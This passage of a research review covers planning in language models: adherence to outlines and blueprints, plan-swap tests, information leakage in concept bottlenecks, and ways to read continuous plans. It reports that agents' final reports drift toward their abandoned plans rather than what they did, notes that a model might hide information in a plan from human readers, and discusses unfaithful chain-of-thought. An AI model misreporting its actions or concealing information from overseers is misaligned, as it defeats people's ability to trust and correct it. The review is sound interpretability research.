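Narayan and colleagues measured adherence directly in their experiments with question-answer blueprints. Annotators checked whether each question-answer pair in the plan appeared in the summary. The table shows the share that was missing:

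| System | Answers from web pages | Wikipedia introductions | TV episode summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole blueprint first | 6.3% | 2.0% | 26.6% |
| Answers only | 13.2% | 5.8% | 63.0% |
| One sentence at a time | 5.0% | 2.8% | 12.0% |
| Human summary | 3.6% | 1.6% | 4.5% |

A program derived the blueprints in the last row from the human summaries, so those figures mostly reflect errors in the blueprints or the checking. On the first two tasks, the systems that wrote from full question-answer pairs came close to those figures. The answers-only system did worse, at least partly because it didn't have the questions when it wrote the summary.

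The TV blueprints were much longer, averaging 28 pairs in the training data compared with 8 to 10 for the other tasks. Planning one sentence at a time left out fewer than half as many pairs as planning everything first. Part of that difference may come from the limit on output length.

The same model writes the plan and the summary from the same source documents, so the two would overlap even if the model ignored the plan when writing the summary. Editing the plan and seeing how the summary changes provides better evidence. Narayan and colleagues edited a plan about Old English Bulldogs to include a question about what the breed was for, and the new summary explained that people bred it for fighting in public arenas. Removing questions from a plan about Hinduism shortened the summary from four sentences to one.

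These are selected examples, but Narayan and colleagues also tested one kind of edit systematically. A program deleted every question that the source documents couldn't answer, and the model wrote the summary again. For the system that planned the whole blueprint first, the share of summary sentences supported by the source rose from 60.6% to 64.4% on the Wikipedia task. It rose for the other systems and tasks too, mostly by a few points or less.

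The strongest causal evidence that text follows a written plan comes from FROST, the system that plans with lists of names, dates and numbers. Narayan and colleagues replaced FROST's own list with the one from the human-written summary. The match between the names and numbers in FROST's summaries and those in the human ones rose from 55.5 to 98.6 out of 100 on one-sentence news summaries, and from 53.2 to 97.3 on longer ones. A score for pairs of neighbouring words in the lists, which depends on their order, rose from 49.9 to 96.2 on the longer summaries. FROST would not have chosen many of these names itself, so the supplied plan must have caused most of the change.

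FROST can follow a bad plan just as closely. Narayan and colleagues gave it the plan "Brent Crude, Unions" for an article about a warning from Lord Browne, the former head of BP. The summary contained both planned terms but falsely attributed the warning to "the former chief executive of the Unions".

### Longer texts

There is less evidence for texts of several thousand words. *RAPID* (2025) describes a system that plans long articles before writing them with GPT-4o. Removing the plan made the articles less well organized and less accurate. But the version without a plan also wrote its sections in parallel, each without access to the others, and this missing context could explain much of the loss.

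Models often fail to meet a simpler requirement, the requested length. In Wu and colleagues' tests, models followed length instructions significantly less well beyond about 1,000 words. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo often scored near zero for length when asked for 4,000 to 20,000 words. Those models are now old. A text of the wrong length can also still cover its outline, so these results don't show whether models drop more of the planned content towards the end.

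AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, also depart from their written plans. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), agents abandoned about a quarter of the steps they had stated.

### Swapping plans

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowing What to Solve Before How*, carried out a full plan-swap test on mathematics problems. Their models first write a "preplan", which identifies the type of problem, useful tools and likely pitfalls. They then write a plan and a solution. Wang and Zhang replaced the preplan and let the model write the rest. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on MATH-500, taking the majority answer from 16 attempts:

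| Preplan | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 97.2 | 84.8 | 88.6 | 65.8 |
| Own, sentences shuffled | 96.4 | 82.6 | 87.2 | 57.8 |
| Placeholder without content | 94.2 | 80.2 | 86.4 | 59.4 |
| From another problem | 46.8 | 27.8 | 36.4 | 37.0 |

Replacing the preplan with one from another problem lowered accuracy by 29 to 57 points, while replacing it with a placeholder lowered accuracy by only 2 to 6. A wrong preplan misled the models, but they could solve most of the problems without a useful one. So a large effect from swapping plans shows that a model uses its plan, but not that it needs one to solve the problem.

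Wang and Zhang conclude that the models rely on the preplan's content rather than its order. The results for the three Qwen models support this, but Llama did slightly worse with its own sentences shuffled than with the placeholder.

Similar tests on image generators help identify which part of a plan matters. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (Xu, Zeng and Zhao, 2026) studied models that write a passage of reasoning before drawing. In one model, this passage raised the image score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 2. Filler text of about the same length lowered the score by 0.05, while one sentence from an unrelated language model raised it by 0.34. That sentence only named the subject and gave a few identifying details, so most of the benefit came from establishing what to draw.

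When Xu and colleagues edited individual details in the plan, only colour changes reliably appeared in the image. Putting the same details in the user's prompt worked no better, so the generators had trouble drawing them wherever the instruction appeared. A failed edit test can therefore mean that the realizer cannot make the change. In one system, the plan could also be too long for the realizer's text encoder. Cutting it off at the encoder's limit left 272 of 286 images byte-for-byte identical.

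### Studies of written reasoning

Many of these tests resemble earlier tests of chain-of-thought reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes two of them. The first cuts the reasoning short and asks for an answer. The second inserts a mistake, lets the model continue from there and checks whether the final answer changes. If it doesn't, the reasoning may be post hoc, justifying an answer the model would have given anyway.

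*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) found that models needed relatively little of their reasoning to reach the same answer. Corrupting the reasoning changed the answer much more often when the model had split the question into smaller ones. A blueprint is also a list of questions, but nobody has shown that this makes the text depend more on the blueprint.

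Later studies locate the effect more precisely. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts single steps and removes everything after them to find where the influence on the answer is greatest. *LIFT* (2025), which is about training models to be more faithful under such interventions, measures the effect of cutting the reasoning off before step i as

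$$s_i = \log p(a \mid q, r) - \log p(a \mid q, r_{<i})$$

where q is the question, r the full reasoning and a the answer. A high value means that the answer depends on the steps from i onwards. Because this test only removes text, it avoids a problem with inserted mistakes, which can look so unnatural that they disrupt the model for other reasons.

Newer models that reason at length before answering seem to be more faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports an improvement but still finds unfaithful reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier study that also found three such models, including DeepSeek-R1, substantially more faithful than ordinary models. That study used only one kind of test, in which the prompt hints at the answer the user prefers.

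The methods apply to writing plans better than the results do. An answer to a multiple-choice question is short, and the model may have chosen it before writing any reasoning. A letter involves many decisions, and the evidence for implicit plans in ordinary models mostly concerns the next few words, so a model is less likely to have chosen the whole letter's content before writing the outline. But it can still take obvious content, such as the refund request, directly from the instructions. An experiment on plans needs to test each item separately, because a single score for the whole text would not show which items depend on the plan.

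### Training for adherence

Training a model on plans derived from finished texts encourages it to rely on its plan, because the plans it learns from are accurate. Similarly, when the plans were sentence codes, a model trained on true codes followed its plan about twice as often as one trained on predicted codes. But neither method forces the text to follow the plan. The FROST paper suggests adding a checklist of planned names or restricting which words the model can write.

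Reinforcement learning can reward adherence directly. Wang and Zhang used the reward

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{adherence}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{format}} - 0.1\,R_{\text{spoiler}}$$

A judge model sets $R_{\text{adherence}}$ by comparing the plan with the preplan, without considering whether the plan is good. $R_{\text{format}}$ depends on whether all the parts appear in order. $R_{\text{spoiler}}$ penalizes a preplan that already works out the solution, because adhering to it would be trivial.

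Adding the adherence reward raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 0.4 to 1.0 points across the four models. Wang and Zhang also credit it for the models' reliance on the preplan. But they ran the swap tests on models trained with the reward, so the tests don't show how much those models would have relied on the preplan without it. The reward covers only the step from preplan to plan, so it doesn't measure whether the solution follows the plan.

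Relying too much on a plan can be harmful. In *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, one version of the robot depended so heavily on its target that its response to changes in the images it saw fell to 27% of the original level, and it succeeded at only 15% of its tasks. A better version kept 82% of that response while raising the target's influence from 0.6% to 42.6% of the effect of random variation. A writing model similarly needs to follow its outline while still responding to the instructions and the text so far.

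### When a writer should depart from the plan

Good writers often change their plans, so perfect adherence may be the wrong goal. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* relates its findings to the work of Lucy Suchman, who argued that plans are resources for action and don't specify it completely. When agents departed from their plans, people were no more likely to intervene later. This suggests many departures were harmless, though people may not have noticed every problem. But when an agent had abandoned its plan, its final report moved back towards the plan and away from what the agent had done.

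*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) allows full marks for adherence when an agent departs from its plan, if the agent explains why and follows the revised plan exactly. In the refund letter, if the model discovers the 27 March deadline, it should change the reply date in the plan before writing the last paragraph, and the letter should match the new date.

If a system updated its plan after each paragraph to match what it had just written, the text would follow the plan perfectly, but the updated plan would have had no causal effect on that paragraph.

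## Information that leaks through or around the plan

A planner could produce a vector labelled "ask for a refund" that also holds the £40 price and the date of the birthday. If the realizer uses those details, information is leaking through the plan. Researchers have studied leakage most closely in concept bottleneck models, which mostly classify images.

### Concept bottleneck models

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes a network in two parts. The first part, g, predicts a list of human-chosen concepts from the input x, and the second part, f, predicts the answer from those concepts alone:

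$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c)$$

For a knee X-ray, the concepts might be bone spurs and nine other clinical features, and the answer might be a grade for arthritis severity. A doctor who disagrees about the bone spurs can correct that concept, and the grade should change to match.

There are three ways to train the two parts:

- **Independent:** f learns from the true concepts, without using g's predictions.
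- **Sequential:** g learns to predict the concepts first, and f then learns from g's predictions.
- **Joint:** both parts learn together, from errors in the concepts and errors in the answer.

A concept such as "bone spurs present" is either true or false, but g usually passes f a score between 0 and 1, called a soft concept. The difference between 0.73 and 0.74 means little to a doctor, but f can learn to use it.

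*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) trained X-ray models with only one concept each. If the bottleneck worked, such a model should do about as well as a predictor given that concept's true value. For one concept, that predictor had an error of 0.78, while the jointly trained model had an error of 0.45. Joint models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50 whichever concept they used, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten. They must have predicted the grade mostly from information other than the concept itself.

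### Odd and even digits

Leakage is unsurprising under joint training, which rewards g for helping with the answer. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found leakage even when g had never trained on the answer. They used a set of handwritten digits that contained no 4s or 5s and had equal numbers of odd and even digits. They trained one network on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", for which the correct value was always "no". They then froze this network and trained a second one to predict from the two scores whether a digit was odd or even.

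The true concept values are the same for every image, so a predictor that used them would be right 50% of the time. The second network was right 69% of the time.

The scores vary because they depend on how far an image is from the boundary the first network learned for each concept. A digit that looks slightly like a 4 gets a slightly higher "is a 4" score, and that resemblance is a clue to which digit it is. The "is a 4" scores correlated at −0.72 with the main direction in which the images vary, and a predictor using only that direction was right 86% of the time.

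Margeloiu and colleagues found that the sequential model had a slightly lower error than predictors given the true concept for nine of the ten concepts. They concluded that the two do about equally well, but the difference fits Mahinpei and colleagues' finding that some information leaks under sequential training too.

Mahinpei and colleagues tested a jointly trained bottleneck model on an artificial dataset where the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent conditions held. The model had labels for only two of the conditions. A network given the true values of those two reached an AUC of 0.875, where AUC is the probability of ranking a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. The bottleneck model reached 0.999, so its scores for the two labelled conditions must also have carried information about the third. When the researchers added an unlabelled slot for the third condition,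 the model did not reliably use the slot for it, and the labelled scores still leaked information.

### Measuring leakage

Newer work defines leakage with mutual information, I(A; B), the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), a predicted concept $\hat C_i$ leaks information about the answer Y when

$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

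where $C_i$ is the true concept. In the digit experiment the right-hand side is 0, so everything that the scores revealed about odd and even was leakage.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, defined one score for this excess and another for what predicted concepts reveal about one another beyond what the true ones do. The two scores strongly predicted how models responded when someone corrected their concepts. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) instead measures what the soft concept scores add once the yes-or-no values are known. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains one classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones, then measures how much better the second one does, without using mutual information.

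These quantities are difficult to estimate. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested their own leakage measure, mainly on artificial data, and found that its stability depended on the type of classifier used to estimate it.

A low score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied the first of Parisini and colleagues' scores to four designs, with one training run each. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052, and a design that represents each concept as a vector scored 0.098. A design called ECBM scored 0.002, because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts.

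### Leakage and bypass in a planned text

The same two problems can occur in a planned text. Let C be the instructions, Z the plan, M the plan's stated meaning and X the text. Then

$$\text{leakage} = I(X; Z \mid M), \qquad \text{bypass} = I(X; C \mid Z)$$

Leakage is the information the plan contains about the text beyond the plan's stated meaning. The bypass term is the additional information the instructions provide about the text once the plan is known, and it is 0 in a strict bottleneck.

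Suppose someone changes "refund" to "replacement" in the plan for the second paragraph. If the rest of the vector still holds the old details, the letter may request both a new lamp and the £40 back. If the realizer can bypass the plan, the letter may still request the refund mentioned in the instructions. Swapping in a plan from another letter can expose a bypass but not leakage, because the hidden details move with the plan.

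A capable model might also hide information in a plan deliberately, in a form that a person reading it would miss.

### An unlabelled channel beside the concepts

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, built a text generator with a bypass and then tried to keep certain information out of the bypass. A short list of concepts can't determine every word, so they put two layers side by side on top of Llama-3-8B. One layer has a labelled unit for each concept, such as "sport" or "business" for news. The other layer, the bypass, has no labels and carries everything else. A final linear layer uses both to predict the next token.

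The final layer could get the topic from the unlabelled layer and make the labelled units irrelevant. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues added a linear classifier that learns to predict the concept from the unlabelled layer's output. If $p_k$ is the probability it gives to concept k, the unlabelled layer trains to minimize

$$L_e = \sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

This is lowest when all the probabilities are equal and the classifier can only guess. The training is adversarial because the classifier keeps learning while the layer is trained to make it fail. After training, the classifier is no longer needed.

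To test control, Sun and colleagues set one concept's unit to a high value and the others to 0, generated text without a prompt, and had another model classify it. The "no effect" column below gives the score a model would get if its text didn't depend on the units. The perplexity figures come from the original Llama model.

| Training texts | Concepts | No effect | Control, ordinary training | Control, adversarial training | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, adversarial |
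|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 50% | 57% | 82% | 59.2 | 116.2 |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 50% | 69% | 95% | 12.4 | 13.0 |
| News | 4 | 25% | 52% | 85% | 17.9 | 18.3 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 14 | 7% | 21% | 76% | 35.1 | 37.6 |

Adversarial training greatly improved control on all four datasets. Sun and colleagues describe control without it as close to random, which is roughly accurate for film reviews but understates the control for news and encyclopedia entries. The labelled units identified the concept in existing text almost equally well under both kinds of training, with differences of less than 0.4 percentage points. Their accuracy in identifying concepts therefore didn't show whether the generated text depended on those concepts.

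Fluency fell only slightly except on film reviews, where perplexity nearly doubled. Sun and colleagues consider that acceptable, since the perplexity of text that isn't fluent can reach about 500. But on Yelp reviews, an ordinary fine-tuned Llama had a perplexity of 6.6, about half that of either version with concepts.

A linear classifier can miss information that a more complex network would find. That matters less here because the final layer is also linear, but a planning model with many decoder layers would probably need a stronger classifier. The concepts are also very broad, and choosing between sport and business is much easier than specifying what request a paragraph should contain.

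### How many bits a plan can hold

Another way to limit leakage is to make the plan too small to hold much else. A plan that can take K different values carries at most $\log_2 K$ bits. NCP-ArchPreview, which trains with next-concept prediction, has 32 codebooks of 128 entries, so choosing one entry from each gives

$$32 \times \log_2 128 = 32 \times 7 = 224 \text{ bits}$$

Each of its concepts covers four tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it takes at most $4 \times \log_2 100{,}000 \approx 66$ bits to specify any four tokens exactly. The table makes the same comparison for other designs, assuming that vocabulary and sentences of 20 tokens:

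| Plan | Capacity | Text it covers | Enough to specify any such text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 1,024 writing actions | 10 bits | A sentence | 332 bits |
| ConceptLM, 12 codebooks of 64 | 72 bits | Four tokens | 66 bits |
| NCP-ArchPreview | 224 bits | Four tokens | 66 bits |
| Quantized Large Concept Model | 832 bits | A sentence | 332 bits |

Only the writing action is too small to hold the exact wording. Real text also needs far fewer bits than the last column shows, because most token sequences are nonsense. For a model with a perplexity of 20, four tokens carry about $4 \times \log_2 20 \approx 17$ bits on average.

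Capacity is only an upper limit on what a plan actually tells the realizer:

$$I(X; Z) \le H(Z) \le \log_2 K$$

H(Z), the entropy of the plan, is below the limit if the planner uses some combinations of codebook entries more than others, or if several codebooks record the same information. Even less information reaches the text if some differences between plans don't affect the realizer's output.

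Experiments on ConceptLM suggest that capacity has little effect in practice. Liu and colleagues varied the number of codebooks in a small model from 2 to 48, which raises the nominal capacity from 12 to 288 bits. Perplexity on general text stayed between 12.62 and 12.68.

One likely reason is that the plan can carry more than 12 bits. The 12-bit figure assumes that the model picks one entry from each codebook, but ConceptLM and NCP-ArchPreview both pass on a weighted mixture of all the entries. A choice between two entries carries one bit, while a weight with 1,000 distinguishable values carries about ten. Like the soft score for "is a 4" in the digit experiment, these weights can carry extra information.

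In NCP-ArchPreview, each codebook has 128 weights that must add up to 1, so 127 of them are free. The 32 codebooks together have 4,064 free numbers, compared with 4,096 numbers in an ordinary hidden state of the model. Even if each free number had only two distinguishable values, the concept could hold 4,064 bits, 18 times the nominal figure. The codebooks therefore put very little limit on how much information the concept can hold, although the *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* describes prediction through them as a constrained space.

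### The bypass in next-concept models

A second likely reason is that the decoder can do without the concept. Both models add the predicted concept $b_t$ to the token encoder's hidden state $h_t$ and predict the next token from the sums so far:

$$\tilde h_t = h_t + b_t, \qquad p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}) = P(\tilde h_1, \dots, \tilde h_t)$$

The hidden states $h_t$ already contain what an ordinary language model would use.

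In NCP-ArchPreview, information can also reach the decoder through two sets of residual connections. One comes directly from the encoder's layers. The other comes from the concept module's layers and carries hidden states that have not passed through the codebooks. Replacing the weighted mixtures with single entries would therefore not be enough to limit what the concept module can send.

Removing these extra routes would probably raise the loss only slightly. In a version with 1 billion parameters, adding connections between modules to those within modules lowered the loss by only 0.005. Removing $h_t$ would be much harder, because the concept would then have to carry every name and number that might appear in the next four tokens. The bypass makes the plan optional, but the decoder still responds to the predicted concepts, as fine-tuning only the codebooks and their prediction layers showed.

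### Remedies and their cost

Hard codes replace each soft score with a yes or no, or each mixture with a single entry. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports an extreme case on an artificial dataset, where accuracy fell from 99.5% with soft concepts to 48.6% with hard ones. Hard codes also make training harder. Liu and colleagues used mixtures because picking a single entry would have blocked the gradient.

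Researchers disagree about whether hard concepts can leak information. Parisini and colleagues say that they can't, by definition, if the two parts of the model train independently. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the images. The disagreement is partly about what counts as leakage. The true values of those random concepts contain the same information, so it isn't leakage under a definition that compares predicted concepts with true ones. Under either definition, a planning model has the same practical problem, because many meaningless codes can together identify a sentence.

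*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) notes that models with hard concepts usually perform worse. It cites 2022 work by Havasi and colleagues on adding a side channel that bypasses the concepts, which improves performance but makes the model harder to interpret and correct.

Independent training prevents the second part from learning accidental patterns in the scores. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that, of the three methods, only this one may make concept bottlenecks work as intended. In the original experiments on identifying bird species, the error rate was 24.0% with independent training and 19.9% with joint training. On X-rays the difference was much smaller (0.435 against 0.418). The equivalent for text is to train the realizer on true plans. When the plans were writing actions, this improved adherence to the plan but raised perplexity somewhat.

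A narrower plan has no room for details such as an order number, so the realizer must get them another way. One option is a separate channel for names, dates and amounts, with adversarial training like that of Sun and colleagues to keep the request out of that channel. The channel would still bypass the plan, but only for these details, so changing "refund" to "replacement" in the plan should change the letter.

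Designers can also use leakage to improve a plan. Mahinpei and colleagues point out that if soft concepts predict the answer better than hard ones, the list of concepts may be incomplete or wrong for the task. If amounts disappear from the letters when a designer switches to hard codes, the plan probably needs a field for amounts.

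## Reading continuous plans and written plans

Because plans can leak, people who want to inspect one before the letter exists need to know how far they can trust what they read. That depends on the kind of plan:

| Plan | How a person reads it | What the reading can miss | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written outline | Directly | Whether the realizer uses it | Edit an item and generate the text again |
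| Discrete code | Through a label based on passages that share the code | Differences among those passages | Predict from the label which new passages have the code |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | Through a label based on passages that activate it | The feature's effect on the output | Make the same prediction, then turn the feature up or down |
| Sentence vector | By decoding it or looking up similar sentences | Exact details and choices still open | Encode the decoded text and compare the two vectors |

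### Written outlines

People can read and edit an outline without special tools, and it can include reasons and conditions that no fixed list of codes would cover.

The main objection is that readable words need not reflect the computation. The realizer may ignore the outline, which a deletion test can reveal. Words can also acquire private meanings when two networks train together. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained pairs of small networks in which one described a hidden state in words and the other rebuilt the state from the description. The data came from fixed templates, so the correct description was always known. In all five standard runs, the rebuilding network came to depend on false wording. This dependence largely disappeared when Dingeto replaced the rebuilding network with one trained separately, but the dependence on true statements remained.

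A planner and realizer that train together could develop a similar convention. For example, "full refund" in the outline could come to signal a formal tone. Giving the outline to a realizer that has never trained with that planner would help reveal such a convention.

### Labelling codes and features

Entry 212 of a codebook means nothing to a reader until someone labels it. According to *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), researchers first automated labelling for single neurons and then applied it to sparse-autoencoder features. The same procedure works for codes:

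1. A program collects passages that have the code or activate the feature.
2. A language model reads them and writes a short label.
3. A judge, usually also a language model, uses the label to predict which passages in a new set have the code.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the score as the share of correct predictions:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\hat y_m = y_m]$$

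Here M is the number of passages, $y_m$ records whether passage m has the code, and $\hat y_m$ is the judge's prediction.

The score depends heavily on which other passages are in the set. Suppose code 212 covers full refunds, code 845 covers partial refunds, and the label for 212 is "asks for money back". With 50 passages from code 212 and 50 random ones, the judge could score nearly 100%. If the other 50 come from code 845, the score drops to 50%, because the label fits both codes. *DECODE* (2026) describes this problem in sparse autoencoders, where two features might each respond to an arbitrary subset of mathematical terms but seem meaningful when tested alone. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore includes harder examples, in which the feature is inactive but a similar one is active.

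Even a high interpretability score doesn't show that the feature is real. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with random baselines. The trained autoencoders scored 0.90 for interpretability and the baselines scored 0.87. On artificial data with known features, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, even though their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance.

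Labels usually describe the text that activates a feature, but readers of a plan need to know what the feature will make the model write. *From Input to Output* (2026) interpreted features in both ways and found that the two interpretations usually weren't equivalent. For example, a feature might activate on complaints about late delivery and make "refund" more likely. To label a plan feature, researchers should therefore also increase its activation and read the resulting text, as Tack and colleagues did with CoCoMix.

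Single codes are easier to label than combinations. Many of Cornille and colleagues' largest clusters matched recognizable parts of a biography. But NCP-ArchPreview mixes entries from 32 codebooks, so even with labels for all 4,096 entries, a reader wouldn't know what a particular mixture means.

### Turning a vector back into text

The simplest way to read a sentence vector z is nearest-neighbour lookup. A program encodes a large collection of sentences 𝒟 and returns the one whose vector is most similar:

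$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \cos\big(E(x), z\big)$$

Here E is the encoder. The result is always a real sentence from the collection, so if no sentence there asks for £40, the program might return a request for £25.

SONAR comes with a decoder, which can produce new sentences from vectors. The Large Concept Model uses this decoder to write its text, so decoding the model's next vector gives exactly the sentence the model will write. The reading is accurate but gives no advance warning. The paragraph plans in Meta's later experiment are more useful for inspection, because a person can decode one before the model writes any of the paragraph.

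Many encoders have no matching decoder, including Sentence-T5, which DGLM and STAR-LDM use for their plans. Embedding inversion trains a separate network to recover the text. Morris and colleagues introduced the best-known method, vec2text, in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023). *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) describes its correction loop:

1. A network guesses the text from the target vector e.
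2. The encoder turns the guess into a vector ê.
3. A second network receives e, ê, the difference e − ê and the words of the guess, and writes a corrected version.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3.

In its best setting, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied the method to newer encoders, using 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each category and at most five corrections. The table shows the share they recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces:

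| Encoder | Health instructions | General instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, also used in the 2023 work | 14.8% | 11.1% |
| Mistral's mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |

The newer encoders were easier to invert than the old one, so the drop from 92% probably reflects the different texts and the more limited search. Even when the wording was wrong, the recovered prose was usually close to the original, with average similarity above 87 out of 100 for every encoder. Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure names and numbers separately. For the refund letter, inversion would probably recover the request but might change the amount.

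### Why a fluent decoding can be wrong

A decoder learns from vectors that an encoder computed from real text. A planner can produce a vector unlike any of these, perhaps by blending several possible sentences. The decoder still produces text, which is likely to be fluent because the decoder was trained on real sentences. A reader therefore can't tell from the text's fluency how poorly it represents the vector.

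Decoding can also hide uncertainty. If a vector assigns a probability of 0.51 to a refund request and 0.49 to a replacement request, a decoder that always picks the more likely option will write "refund" every time. Sampling 20 decodings would show that the plan leaves the choice open.

One check is to encode the decoded sentence and measure how far its vector is from the original. With D as the decoder, the distance is

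$$d = \lVert E(D(z)) - z \rVert$$

A large distance means that the sentence represents the vector poorly, but a small distance doesn't guarantee that the details are right. After one correction step on Wikipedia text, vec2text's guesses had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to the target vectors, where 1 is the maximum, but none of them matched the original text exactly. A small error in a SONAR vector can also change a number in the decoded sentence. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) instead swaps in a different hidden state and checks whether the reading changes.

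Unusual vectors can still decode well. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) added and subtracted hidden states to form analogies, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". The decoded descriptions mostly named the expected answer and rarely mentioned the subtracted word.

### Reasoning in sentence vectors

Hwang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Predict Sentence by Sentence* (also titled *Latent Reasoning via Sentence Embedding Prediction*), tested whether a model can reason in vectors that people can decode. They adapted GPT-2 to predict one vector for each reasoning step and compared two kinds of embedding:

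- A semantic embedding encodes a finished step, and a decoder learns to reconstruct that step from it.
- A contextual embedding encodes the question and the earlier steps, and a decoder learns to write the next step from it.

A variant of the contextual embedding adds a loss that pulls it towards the semantic embedding of the same step. The decoder reconstructed at least 98.5% of steps exactly from semantic embeddings.

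The reasoning model predicts each vector from the question and the earlier vectors. Its main loss, as in SONAR-LLM, is how well a frozen decoder can write the true step from the predicted vector. The model can then pass the vector directly to the next step, or decode it into a sentence and encode that sentence again. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Method | Logic | Commonsense | Mathematics | Stacking blocks |
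|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning steps | 76.7 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 36.8 |
| Written reasoning | 77.5 | 35.7 | 43.4 | 84.3 |
| Semantic, vectors only | 86.0 | 27.5 | 29.6 | 30.8 |
| Semantic, decoded each step | 83.6 | 28.5 | 38.9 | 32.9 |
| Contextual, vectors only | 92.6 | 37.0 | 37.4 | 70.5 |
| Contextual, decoded each step | 91.4 | 35.2 | 39.0 | 70.0 |
| Contextual with semantic loss, vectors only | 81.6 | 35.5 | 38.3 | 80.8 |
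| Contextual with semantic loss, decoded each step | 79.8 | 40.3 | 37.1 | 76.3 |

Semantic embeddings preserve a step most exactly, but they did worse at reasoning than plain contextual embeddings on every task, whether or not the model decoded each step. In one case the gap was only 0.1 points.

Decoding each step makes the readable text part of the computation, because later steps can use earlier ones only through their sentences. With plain contextual embeddings, decoding lowered scores by at most 1.8 points and raised the mathematics score by 1.6. It also made the model less sensitive to noise added to the vectors, but it requires more computation. With vectors only, the contextual model with the semantic loss used 30% to 62% less computation than written reasoning.

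These are small models on narrow tasks. Hwang and colleagues also report each method's best test score among its saved versions, which probably makes all the scores a little too high.

### SentenceLens

SentenceLens, a tool from the same paper, applies the sentence decoder to hidden states from the model's intermediate layers, so a person can read sentences from partway through a step. For a question about why someone would take a bus to work, where the correct answer was "commute", layer 20 decoded to "A person spends time commuting to work" before the model had finished its first step.

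Another question was why a hungry person would go fishing. The model correctly chose "catching fish", but the last two decoded steps before the answer described fishing as a recreational activity, which better fits the wrong option "have fun". An intermediate layer had been decoded as a sentence about catching fish for food. Either the answer depended on information that the decoded steps left out, or those steps had little influence on it.

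Hwang and colleagues gave only examples of SentenceLens and didn't change the intermediate states to test their effect. The decoder was trained on final-layer vectors, so hidden states from earlier layers may be unlike its training data. GPT-4o rated the decoded steps as mostly moderate in quality, but below written reasoning and weakest in soundness. Its interpretability rating measured how clear the argument was to a reader, not whether the argument matched the model's computation.

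### Rebuilding a vector from its description

A newer method describes a vector in free text and then tests the description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe a hidden state h and another to rebuild it from the description alone. They measure the result as the fraction of variance explained:

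$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

Here ĥ is the rebuilt state and h̄ is the average state. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

They applied this to the "grab it" couplet with Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break, the description mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", rebuilt a vector from each version of the description, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's hidden state. This redirected the rhyme about half the time. So a person can sometimes change an implicit plan by editing its description in words, and a similar method might work for a planner's vectors.

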